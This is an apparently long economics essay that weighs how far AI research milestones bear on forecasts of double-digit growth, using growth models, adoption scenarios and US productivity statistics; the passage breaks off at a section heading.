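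Laboratory work depends on manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the set, even though, according to Stanford HAI, AI had by then reached or approached the human baseline on a well-known test of PhD-level science questions. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models might produce a different result. With 153 participants, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

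### Which milestones are better evidence of useful work

A milestone is better evidence of useful work when the AI did more of the job. Completing a freelance project to a client's standard is better evidence than answering an exam question, because the AI had to interpret the brief and produce something the client could use. The evidence is stronger still if the developer also reports the cost and the failures, since a client has to pay for the work and deal with the failures. By these standards, the rise on the Remote Labor Index to 41.3% should change a forecast of output per hour more than the Riemann proof should.

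Solved problems are more informative about work that a computer can check. A company that wants faster code can run a thousand attempts, test them automatically and keep the best, much as OpenAI did with its 4,000 mathematics problems. Success at proving theorems may therefore carry over easily to software and parts of engineering. It carries over less easily to management, teaching or care, where nobody can test a thousand attempts and discard the failures.

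People who give more weight to mathematical milestones can reply that tests of real work measure only what AI can do now. Someone who relied on the Remote Labor Index in late 2025 would have concluded that AI could do almost no freelance work, and would have been wrong within a year. Progress also seems broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found mostly steady improvement across many tasks and few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If that holds, a striking result in mathematics is a reasonable sign that models will soon be better at other written work too, though it doesn't show when people will be able to rely on them.

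The best sign that people can rely on AI for a task is that an organisation has stopped doing it by hand. Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

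## Whether greater capability implies faster growth

If many organisations hand work over to AI, as Epoch AI has begun to do with its charts, national output should rise. Growth of 10% a year or more would require a good deal else to happen as well. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could see 30% a year and beyond. Moll and Imas quote both and find such forecasts common among AI insiders. The argument behind them has five premises:

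1. AI will soon do most of the tasks that people now do for pay.
2. Firms across the whole economy will adopt it quickly.
3. The work AI cannot do will not hold back total output.
4. People will buy the extra output, and firms will invest enough to produce it.
5. AI will automate research, so technology itself will improve faster.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions of their own and think all of them must hold. One, fast automation across the economy, combines the premises about capability and adoption. Three others are that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, that firms find buyers and invest, and that research produces explosive technology growth. The last, which is missing from the optimists' argument, is that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Moll and Imas doubt that all five will hold, and consider growth of 4% to 5% a much more reasonable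 baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

### How growth could reach double digits

Standard theory allows double-digit growth. Moll and Imas point out that a slightly extended textbook model produces it, because automation removes the usual limit on the gains from extra machines. A building firm with ten workers gains a lot from its first digger and very little from its eleventh, because nobody is free to drive it. If the diggers drove themselves, the eleventh could be as useful as the first.

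In the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), full automation raises α to 1 and leaves Y = A × K. If an economy reinvests a share s of its output, and its capital wears out at a yearly rate δ, then

growth = s × A − δ

where A is now the yearly output from each dollar of capital. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, put US capital at about 3.5 years of output and its wear at 5% a year. At that ratio A is 0.29, and an economy that reinvested 25% of its output would grow by 2.1% a year, about as fast as now. To grow by 10%, it would need capital about twice as productive, or it would have to reinvest more than half of what it made.

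Some people expect automated capital to be far more productive than that. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. By the equation above, each dollar of capital would then have to produce about $1.30 a year, even if the economy reinvested 80% of its output. Nobody can check this figure yet, because production still combines capital with human labor.

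The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that well-known projections of explosive growth, including those of Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), draw on this equation. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, among them regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out a roughly tenfold acceleration. That leaves explosive growth possible but doesn't show that it is likely. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys models that together allow almost any outcome, from slower growth to infinite output in a finite time.

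### Whether AI will do most tasks

The autumn's proofs support this premise most directly, and Moll and Imas dispute little of it. But AI that does most tasks could have very different effects from AI that does all of them. In simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham (2025) summarises in a collection of growth forecasts, machines take over every task within 20 years. Growth then rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%.

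Mathematics provides little evidence about physical work. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive, and these employ 62% of American workers. The other 38% include cooks, drivers and electricians. Binder responds that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work. AI may well help design and control them, but factories must still build each one, so physical automation will probably come later. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid advances in robotics out of their scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

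Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Cunningham (2026) thinks true AGI would have extreme economic effects, and suspects that economists who doubt this, including Imas, may have a weaker kind of AI in mind. He seems to be partly right, because Imas and two colleagues at Google DeepMind have since defined "minimal AGI" as AI that at least matches the average person working alone. AI like that could leave a great deal of work to people.

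### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers a reason why AI's rapid gains have changed the economy so little. Most tests measure one AI working alone, but firms produce most of what people buy. A firm's output depends on its members' *competence* (how well they do particular tasks) and *coordination* (how well they work together). The paper presents its results as scenarios that follow from a model, not as forecasts.

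In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, so being bad at one task pulls it down. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the team.

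Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination c,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from having to keep more colleagues informed and working towards the same goal. Output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. The table applies the formula to a team with a competence of 5.

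| Coordination (c) | Best firm size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the coders and writers) | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 28.8 |
| 1.05 | no limit | 45.6 with 10,000 workers, and still rising |

Doubling competence would double every figure in the last column without changing the best firm size. Raising coordination from the human level to 1 would also roughly double output per worker. If coordination exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and only the size of its market limits its growth. A giant firm of AI agents could then suddenly displace many human firms.

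Imas and colleagues use the two thresholds to define four stages:

- *Minimal AGI* at least matches the average person in competence and coordination, but does not beat the best person at every task or pass a coordination of 1.
- *Supercompetent AI* beats everyone at every task but does not pass a coordination of 1.
- *Supercooperative AI* passes a coordination of 1 but does not beat the best person at every task.
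- *Artificial superintelligence* does both.

Today's AI systems seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when passing work on. Newer agents have probably improved, but OpenAI researchers who run thousands of them on open mathematical problems still find coordination difficult. In training, the agents tend to work separately instead of dividing up the work. The 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof are therefore weaker evidence of coordination than their number suggests. Imas adds that most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination, which means that few announcements provide evidence about it.

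### How quickly firms will adopt AI

For small changes, economists can calculate the effect of adoption with a simple formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If AI cuts the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 20%, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. Acemoglu uses this formula, as do Aghion and Bunel. The MIT Stone Center sets out the inputs they chose.

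| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The top two inputs multiply to give the share of tasks affected, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The other two give the average cost saving, which is 14% and 23% respectively. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten. If Acemoglu used Aghion and Bunel's cost saving with his own share of tasks, his estimate would rise only to about 1%.

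If the autumn's results persuaded Acemoglu that AI could do twice as many tasks, his estimate of the ten-year productivity gain would double to 1.3%, or about 0.13 percentage points a year. A proof gives him no reason to change his estimate that firms can profitably automate 23% of those tasks, because it does not show which ones are profitable to automate.

The formula is less reliable for large changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research. Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model in which the gains also attract investment. They describe three scenarios for the United States in 2030 but don't assign them probabilities.

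| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth in the year to the start of 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the 4.7% of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario, which requires extraordinarily fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for 10% of those, so AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario requires that share to reach 30% by the start of 2030, about a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

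Earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and they used it for few of their tasks. Optimists can reply that office workers already have the computers they need, and that people adopted chatbots very quickly. Korinek and colleagues say even the 60% in their extreme scenario is below the recent pace of chatbot adoption. New AI-run firms could also take customers from firms that are slow to change, though that probably depends on coordination that present systems lack.

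High growth in 2030 might not last. Much of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from the speed at which AI takes over cognitive work, and the amount of that work is limited. Once AI does all of it, further growth has to come from doing it better, automating physical work or developing new ideas.

### Whether the remaining work will hold output back

Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of office work, x, and physical work, y, and begins with 1 unit of each. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can use more of one in place of the other. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, and so do Imas and colleagues for skills within a firm. At that value, total output is

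Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

If AI makes office work unlimited, 1/x falls to zero and output only doubles, from 1 to 2. Over 15 years, that is growth of 4.7% a year.

| Office work (x) | Total output | Share of spending that goes on office work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

A tenfold increase in office work already gives the economy 82% of all the growth it can get from this source. Spending also shifts towards physical work, which has become relatively expensive, so further progress in office work affects a smaller part of the economy. Moll and Imas have this in mind when they ask for continued high spending on what AI automates. They mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", such as care, that customers want from a person.

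Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, observe that agriculture's share of GDP fell as it became very productive. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

The best reply is that workers can change jobs. If AI takes over all the office work and every office worker switches to physical work, y rises from 1 to 2 and total output rises to 4 instead of 2. Over 15 years, that is growth of 9.7% a year, almost double digits. But few accountants can quickly become electricians. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, partly because they struggle to change occupation. Extra workers also can't immediately relieve a shortage of land or electricity.

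AI might also take over more than half of the work. At an elasticity of 0.5, if AI could do a share s of all work in unlimited amounts, output would grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). Growth of 10% a year for 15 years makes an economy 4.2 times as large, which would require AI to take over at least 76% of all work. If every displaced worker moved into the remaining jobs, the limit would be 1/(1 − s)², and 51% would be enough.

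These results depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not measured well. The value of 0.5 comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. In the next table, physical work stays at 1 unit and office work is unlimited.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum output | Yearly growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6% |
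| 0.5 | 2 | 4.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 512 | 52% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Two people could agree about everything AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether to expect double-digit growth, because one believes the value is 0.75 and the other believes it is 0.5. More theorems would not settle the disagreement, but it might be settled by evidence about how customers and firms respond when office work becomes cheap.

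Potlogea and Ho find that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They use GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and growth, with a default elasticity of about 0.6. At that elasticity, unlimited output of 30% of tasks would raise total output by at most 73%, though GATE also includes investment, which can raise the limit. A 73% rise is 20% a year over three years, but only 3.7% a year over fifteen. So bottlenecks limit how much output can rise, but even a fairly modest rise can produce a few years of very fast growth if it happens quickly. According to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, GATE's default scenario had world output growing by 23% in 2027, and nothing in the current figures suggests that this is about to happen.

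Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the record of past automation to argue the opposite. They estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation therefore raises output mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve faster, but the tasks left to people still limit total output. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they project output about 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The model may still be right, but its forecasts will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

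### Whether demand and investment will keep up

Every dollar of output is also somebody's income, so in principle people can always afford everything the economy produces. The worry is that the income will go to people who don't spend it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas recalls the writer Martin Ford's argument that workers are also the main customers, so an economy that replaces them with machines must eventually shrink.

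The extreme scenario provides numbers for this worry. By 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Total wages are therefore almost the same as they would have been (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Workers as a group can still buy what they would have bought, which is a good reply to the claim that output must shrink. But all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. If they don't spend or invest that income, firms can't sell the extra output, and growth will fall short.

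The scenario can't show which of these will happen, because Korinek and colleagues leave out how lost jobs reduce spending. The economist Diane Coyle makes a broader objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She writes that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce, and that few examine what the extra production would be for. Growth requires producing things people want, and cheaper reports and software may satisfy only a small part of what they want. Cheaper medicines or homes would satisfy more, but producing them also requires laboratories, trials, land and builders.

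Investment matters almost as much as AI's abilities. Korinek and colleagues find that, in the extreme scenario for AI progress, GDP in 2030 would be 21% higher than without AI if capital responded weakly to higher returns, and 43% higher if investors supplied all the capital firms wanted at today's return. If capital responded weakly, the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. They don't account for people saving less when they expect to be richer, which would make capital more expensive and could slow investment.

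Large technology companies are investing in AI, which supports the optimists. But productivity may have to nearly triple to justify a trillion dollars of spending, according to research by the economist Jessica Wachter described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026). If returns disappoint, companies may cut back before AI has spread to most of the economy.

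Better AI could also reduce output through cyber attacks. Binder reports that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking skills. Defenders benefit from the same skills, as Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries showed, so the net effect on output could be positive or negative. An announcement of better hacking skills might therefore be a reason to lower a growth forecast.

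### Whether automated research will speed up technology

More output from existing technology eventually runs into limits, and new technology can raise them. Economists describe research with an idea production function. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate

g = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

where R is the amount of research and ν is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra research helps, and φ how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is below 1, percentage gains become harder to find as ideas accumulate. Growth in ideas then speeds up only when

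λ × growth of research > (1 − φ) × growth of ideas

Using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 2.86. Research must therefore grow 2.86 times as fast as ideas to keep the growth of ideas steady. Ideas now grow by about 1.7% a year, which requires research to grow by about 4.8%. For ideas to keep growing by 10% a year, research would have to keep growing by nearly 29%.

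A single jump in research therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. If AI made research ten times its usual size overnight and kept it there, the growth of ideas would rise from 1.7% to 17% a year, then fall to about 5.7% after five years and 3.8% after ten. In the long run, growth would return to normal, but the level effect would be an enormous benefit, with the stock of ideas 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been.

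The case for a lasting acceleration is that better technology can produce more research by itself. If each 1% rise in ideas raised research by more than 2.86%, growth would keep speeding up. Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-improve". Automated researchers might provide the necessary growth for a while, because firms can copy them. The computing power in leading AI systems has grown about fourfold each year over the past decade, compared with the 29% a year needed. But spending on computers can't rise that fast for long without exceeding the whole economy, so chips would also have to become much cheaper.

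Computing power and experiments could become the new bottlenecks. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that the Gemini programme would be perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If that is right, extra researchers would not help much without extra chips. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all non-physical research work, output could rise as much as fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where people would still have to run experiments. Chemistry and biology lead to new drugs and materials, which most people would probably notice more than new theorems.

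Korinek and colleagues find that faster research has very little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. They call this a probable lower bound because research in their model never improves AI itself. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably be driven by AI systems that improve themselves. The two statements are compatible because Korinek and colleagues assume productivity gains that already include any such improvement. They do not calculate the improvement, so the scenario can't be evidence that it will happen.

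The scenario shows that Moll and Imas are too strict in requiring explosive technology growth. Growth reaches 15.4% with almost no contribution from the separate research channel, provided AI becomes useful and widespread quickly enough. Sustaining that rate for decades is much more likely to require faster research. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, Matt Clancy calculates that a decade of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of progress. He doubts that economists' models are reliable so far outside historical experience, and that doubt also applies to confident predictions of slow growth.

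In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how research milestones should change such forecasts. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts would hardly change theirs. Neither group thought it would be informative if AI beat people on a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that.

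The experts and superforecasters agreed about AI research but disagreed about the economy. The experts gave at least an 18% chance to each of several extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. There were only 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little.

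### Which premises a milestone bears on

| Premise | What a solved research problem adds | What would be more informative |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do most tasks | Strong evidence for mathematics and similar work, little for physical work | Success at ordinary paid jobs, including physical ones |
| Firms will adopt it fast | Nothing directly | The share of their work that firms do with AI |
| Other work will not hold output back | Nothing | Prices and spending in industries AI cannot automate |
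| Demand and investment will keep up | Nothing, except that it may attract investors | Returns on AI investment, and household spending |
| Automated research will speed up technology | Evidence that AI can do the reasoning part of research | Faster progress in fields that need experiments |

A milestone can still matter a lot to someone who already expects the middle three premises to hold. In the simple formula, the substantial scenario raises TFP by 3.2% by 2030. Raising the share of tasks AI affects from 30% to 50%, as in the extreme scenario, increases this to 5.4%. Also using the extreme scenario's productivity gain on each task brings it to 9.6%, and faster adoption brings it to 14.4%. Greater capability therefore explains more of the difference between the two scenarios than adoption does.

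Adoption would have to increase the most from its mid-2026 level to reach the extreme scenario. The share of suitable tasks that people do with AI would have to rise sixfold, from 10% to 60%, while the share of tasks that AI affects would have to rise by a factor of about 3.6. A mathematical proof is at most indirect evidence for the second increase, since most of the tasks involved are like handling invoices, sales calls and patient records.

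## What growth and productivity figures can show, and how soon

Cheaper handling of invoices, sales calls and patient records would raise output per hour, and the rise would eventually appear in official figures. How soon it appeared would depend mostly on its size. Growth of 10% a year would be obvious almost at once, but statisticians might need five to ten years to be sure that annual growth had risen by one percentage point.

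### How long a new trend takes to show

Productivity growth varies a great deal from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to technology, such as strikes, storms and errors in the data. Averaging over many quarters reduces this noise. If quarterly growth typically strays s points from its trend (its standard deviation), the average over n quarters has a standard error of s/√n. By convention, a change is clear once it is at least two standard errors in size. Detecting a rise of d points in the trend therefore takes

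n = (2s/d)² quarters

With s at 3 points and d at 1, that is 36 quarters, or nine years.

Recent American figures suggest a slightly smaller s. According to The Productivity Institute, a British research centre, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at annual rates of 4.1% in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.9% in the third. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also gives 4.9% for the third quarter of 2026. The year-on-year figures in the same releases imply average growth of about −0.6% in the two quarters before this period and 1.6% in the three quarters in the middle. On these numbers, s is about 2.2 points over eight quarters. The true figure is probably higher, because the two averages hide some of the variation. At 2.2, a one-point rise takes about 20 quarters to detect.

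| Rise in yearly growth | Wait if s is 2.2 points | Wait if s is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points (Acemoglu's estimate for GDP) | 121 years | 225 years |
| 0.5 points | 19 years | 36 years |
| 1 point | 5 years | 9 years |
| 3 points | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 8 points (growth of about 10%) | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

Official figures already show that double-digit growth has not begun, but even a century of them would not be enough to distinguish the effect Acemoglu forecasts for AI from no effect.

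These waits are underestimates. After 20 quarters, a real one-point rise has only an even chance of passing the two-standard-error test, because random variation can pull the measured average down. An 80% chance takes about 39 quarters. The formula also assumes that the rise happens all at once and that economists know the old trend exactly.

The second assumption matters for judging the recent pickup. BLS puts productivity growth at 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019). The gap of 0.8 percentage points is only about 1.5 standard errors after allowing for uncertainty about both averages. The pandemic also made 2020 unusually volatile, which weakens the evidence further. Nearly seven years of data are therefore not enough to establish that the trend has risen.

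Official figures arrive late, and statisticians then revise them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first productivity estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends and a revised one about five weeks later. For the third quarter of 2026, the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put GDP growth for the second quarter at 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and at 2.2% in its next release, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). A 43-day government shutdown delayed the productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months.

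Some revisions affect many quarters at once, and averaging over more quarters does not remove an error they share. Early in 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in six consecutive quarters. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised productivity growth for the whole cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. The 0.2-point increase is a fifth of the one-point rise in the example.

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in a speech covered by Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026) that shifts in productivity growth are "extraordinarily difficult" to spot in real time, and that a permanent rise at first looks much like a temporary one. Central bankers have to set interest rates in the meantime. Kevin Warsh, who leads the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI's benefits to supply justify low rates, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive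 faster than benefits* (2026). Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed replied that it would be risky to count on future productivity to solve today's inflation.

### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth in the latest quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, revised up from 3.4% in the first estimate. BEA also measures the economy by adding up incomes, which should produce the same figure, and that method gave 4.4%. Hours worked did not change, so the whole rise in business output counted as higher productivity.

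One strong quarter is weak evidence of a faster growth trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows quarterly GDP growth ranging from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025. If productivity growth has a trend of 2.3% and a quarterly standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, productivity growth of 4.9% or more should occur by chance in about one quarter in eight. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947.

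A single year of productivity data cannot separate the effect of AI from that of strong demand. Output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year at companies outside finance, which could be cited as evidence that AI is already raising productivity, but it fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

Economists also disagree about the longer pickup. In March, Imas (2026) argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newly revised data were showing signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues think most of the pickup predates generative AI, the kind used in chatbots.

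A rough calculation supports Carollo and colleagues. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If it made that work 35% more productive, as in their modest scenario, total productivity would be about 0.5% higher. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, that is 0.14 points a year, far less than the 0.8-point pickup. Even the 123% gain in their extreme scenario would explain only about half a point a year.

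### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres or by helping people produce more. Only the second effect can continue after the spending stops.

GDP excludes imports, so a company that spends $100 million on an American data centre, $75 million of it on foreign equipment, directly raises GDP by only $25 million. By the third quarter of 2026, such spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of this extra spending (nearly 90% for computers but only about 10% for construction), or about 1% of GDP.

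Carollo and colleagues estimate that imports make up only about half of data-centre spending, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of their paper. At that share, the same extra spending would directly add about 0.65% to GDP, twice as much as at Furman's import share. The national accounts don't list AI separately, so economists have to choose which categories to include and how much of each to treat as imported.

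Some of the spending also replaces other investment. Furman finds that private investment apart from data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports first estimates for that quarter, in which investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. Adding up the spending on AI therefore overestimates how much it has enlarged the economy.

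The building boom may last for years. Companies planned over $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, although shortages are slowing some projects. Delivery times for some gas turbines used to power data centres have risen from two years to more than five. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the buildout could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. If the boom and the related share-price gains disappeared instead, Furman's model suggests that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

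A few years of faster GDP growth could come entirely from construction and equipment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, recommend watching whether productivity rises most in the industries that use AI most. As of July, they judged that the evidence pointed to a construction phase, with little sign yet of broad gains from using AI.

### How much firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. The Census Bureau finds that about 20% of American firms do, while other surveys give figures from 58% to 78%. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries that put the figure at 69%. Carollo and colleagues attribute the differences to how surveys word their questions, choose firms and weight them. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so a survey that gives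 large firms more weight will report a higher share.

More than 40% of American workers use AI in their jobs, but only about 10% use it every day. Firms mostly confine it to a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance. So far, relatively few use it in research and development, where it could do the most to speed up innovation.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, also found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and higher demand, with less from cutting costs.

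The effects on jobs are easier to see among young workers than in total employment. Carollo and colleagues cite a study of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment in this group has fallen by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and workers in less exposed ones, mainly because firms hired fewer young people. This suggests that AI is replacing some junior work, but it doesn't show that firms produce more as a result.

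### Electricity and computers

Optimists can point out that earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s. Many factories first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, after engineers had given each machine its own motor. Factories could then place machines in the order the work required, often in new single-storey buildings. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the delay in productivity gains from computers.

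*Why AI is raising worker productivity* quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth had been about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. It rose to nearly 3% in the decade after 1995, partly because computers improved quickly and partly because other industries, such as retail, reorganised around them. It then fell back to 1.5% in the 2007–2019 cycle. The computer boom therefore raised the level of output but did not permanently raise its growth rate.

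AI could spread faster than either technology because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. But the slow part in both cases was reorganising work, which a firm cannot do just by installing software. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* offers one possible reason for the weak evidence so far, which is that firms are still acquiring and learning new tools and have yet to rethink their business.

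### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* how reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better. A new general-purpose technology requires firms to invest in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as training, new procedures and redesigned products.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI, so measured output falls to 90 units a year. In the fourth year, all 100 return to normal production and the new methods add 6 units a year, raising output to 106. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% and then rises by 18%, and its graph over time looks roughly like a letter J.

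The dip is misleading because the ten workers were producing something valuable that nobody recorded as output. The later jump is also misleading, because much of it comes from those workers returning to their usual jobs. The extra 6 units are a return on 30 worker-years of investment, but statisticians never recorded that investment, so they would attribute the return to total factor productivity.

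Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred the size of such hidden assets from companies' stock-market values. After adjusting for those connected with computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. The estimate depends on investors having valued the companies correctly, because the method would count a bubble in share prices as hidden investment.

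The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, because hidden investment lowers measured output growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. To hide one point of growth a year for five years, annual hidden investment would have to rise by about 5% of GDP, or $1.7 trillion, over that period. Spending on that scale would be hard to miss in firms' payrolls and consulting bills. Surveys find that firms' use of AI is shallow, which suggests that most have not started reorganising on anything near that scale. The gains may still be coming, but there is probably not much hidden output today.

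### When a lag becomes an excuse

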